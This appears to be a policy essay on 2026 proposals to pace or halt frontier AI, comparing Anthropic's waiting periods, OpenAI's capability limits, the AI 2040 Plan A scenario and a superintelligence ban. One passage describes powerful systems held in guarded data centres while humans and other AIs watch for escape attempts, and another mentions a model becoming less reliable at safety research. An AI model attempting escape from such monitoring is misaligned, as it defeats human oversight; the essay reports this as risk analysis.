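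Critics say the 14-day waiting period is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had earlier thought that Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 is more accurate. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that extremely powerful AI is another six generations of models away. Six waits would total 12 weeks, and the true delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

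Amodei still rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they couldn't.

Amodei also believes that a careful company can influence the others, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies often become interested in it. This works best if Anthropic is in the lead, but he admits that staying there speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set an example, which leads others to race as well. He doubts that being first is worth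 it, since Amodei accepts that the method works to some extent even when Anthropic isn't in the lead.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Amodei with rough numbers. If AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it first but only 60 percent when a rival does, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. But that depends on how likely Anthropic is to win the race and how likely others are to follow if it stops. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent. If Anthropic were certain to win, it should stop only if the chance that others would follow was more than 57 percent. If it had only a one-in-three chance of winning, that threshold would drop to 19 percent, because it would give up less by stopping.

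### From preparing to slow down to a ban

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the mildest of the recent calls, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that it concerns preparations for later coordination. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their reasoning is closest to the neglectedness argument. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so nobody has built the tools that all of them may need. The statement also assumes a real risk of losing control, but gives no probability.

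Amodei's legislative proposals go further and include risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators with much the same access as employees, and the waiting period. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei would also block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland agrees that governments should have this power, but expects endless disputes over whether a model is safe enough because the science of assessing risk is still immature. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which is easier to measure.

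These proposals rely on a substantial p(doom) and on the belief that safety work now achieves much more than it used to. Someone could share Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent and still see little point in slowing down if they thought an extra year would barely reduce the risk.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. They say they would give up superintelligence altogether if the alternative were losing human control. Their proposal also assumes a serious risk and does not depend on the value of future generations.

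Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing the company's perplexity figures and offering to work with OpenAI. But he argued that companies could easily game the measure, and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. He also argued that a limit based on it would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of text. If Kaplan is right, the limit could push companies towards the kind of training during which OpenAI's model became less reliable at safety research.

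The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to postpone superintelligence until 2040. The project expects it in 2030 if they do nothing. Axios' *First look* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, as saying that delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings.

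Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes how the agreement would work. The two governments would take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. The AI Futures Project believes they could find 98.5 percent of the existing chips. Companies would then develop stronger models under a shared limit, which both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the greatest human geniuses. These systems would do alignment research inside guarded data centres, while other AI systems and people watched for escape attempts.

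Plan A does not aim for the longest possible delay. Alexander fears that an agreement lasting decades would collapse, as arms control treaties have, or that better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups build dangerous AI. The missing 1.5 percent of chips is another danger. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to start a runaway improvement in AI. The table of secret projects gives only about four years at the eight-month rate, but that is how long a project would take to match a frontier that has stopped advancing. Plan A would also try to slow algorithmic progress.

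Some readers doubt that this would be enough. One argues that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, so what they may tell one another should be restricted. Kokotajlo replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another reader points out that if the American and Chinese governments both learned of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret, and inspecting large data centres would no longer keep the agreement stable.

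Plan A relies on the high-p(doom) argument, since it argues that an uncontrolled race is likely to end in extinction or permanent rule by a small elite. Lifland says making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to reach an agreement with China. If China were determined to race whatever happened, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

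The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute, which organised it, counted almost 65,000 signatories, including eight Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The statement's background text mentions possible extinction, but also economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security. People can therefore support it without a high p(doom), particularly if they think nobody should build superintelligence without public consent.

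How strict the ban would be depends on what counts as scientific agreement. Stuart Russell, who signed the proposal, described it in a comment quoted by The Daily Beast as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense". But researchers' estimates of p(doom) range from almost zero to almost certain, so consensus could take decades. Carlsmith warns against setting such a high standard without asking how quickly safety is improving, because people face other dangers while they wait and many will die before any benefits arrive.

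MIRI's researchers have written the most detailed proposal for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have countries stop dangerous advances in AI capabilities while letting them keep using current, safe applications. It differs from the October statement mainly in covering research that leads towards superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself. The proposal follows most naturally from MIRI's very high p(doom) and its doubts about solving alignment soon.

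| Call | What it would change | What it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet, but governments would prepare ways to slow down | Neglectedness, and some risk of losing control |
| Amodei's essays | Short waits, and a power to block unsafe models | A substantial p(doom), and safety work that makes good use of time |
| OpenAI's proposal | Agreed limits on capability | A substantial p(doom) |
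| *AI 2040: Plan A* | A ten-year delay, with international inspections | A high p(doom) |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No superintelligence without scientific agreement and public support | Several serious risks, and public consent |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | A worldwide halt to dangerous advances | A very high p(doom) |

People can support any of these calls without accepting the utilitarian argument. A total utilitarian with a low p(doom) might support even the strictest one, but only if the delay removed more risk than it added through war, hidden projects or concentrated power. The mildest call makes sense under the widest range of views, since people who disagree about slowing down now may still want the option later.

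### Whether companies are acting out of self-interest

Companies that ask for a slowdown could benefit from it. A shared limit on progress might preserve the leaders' advantage and save them the cost of racing, while new safety rules could be harder for smaller competitors to afford. Amodei writes that coordination would give companies time for alignment work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. He says critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself.

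Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and they rose about 7 percent when the market next opened. Investors apparently did not expect the delay to hurt the company much, although share prices can rise for many reasons. One commenter on the StanislavKrym post asks whether the delay might be "safety-washing". Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and would then have spent the next few weeks on later training stages anyway. Another commenter replies that after such a public promise, an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

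Some of the strongest criticism of Anthropic comes from people who want AI to slow down. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and some argue that it has pushed the industry closer to the danger it now warns about.

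Opponents of a slowdown have commercial interests too. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's September call within a day, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already disagreed. Nvidia earns its money from the chips that companies buy to race. Motives therefore do little to show which side is right about the risk.

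A more useful question is whether a proposal would bind the company that makes it. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of Amodei's strategy, agrees with him that states should remain free to pass laws stricter than a federal one, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted convenient rules would have little reason to support either position. But the delay and the 14-day wait are voluntary, so Anthropic can end them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune that safety requires "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than case-by-case decisions.

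Outside evaluators with employee-level access could check whether a company keeps to its limits. Their findings would be more convincing if the company could not block them. Anthropic, for example, could have blocked METR's October review.
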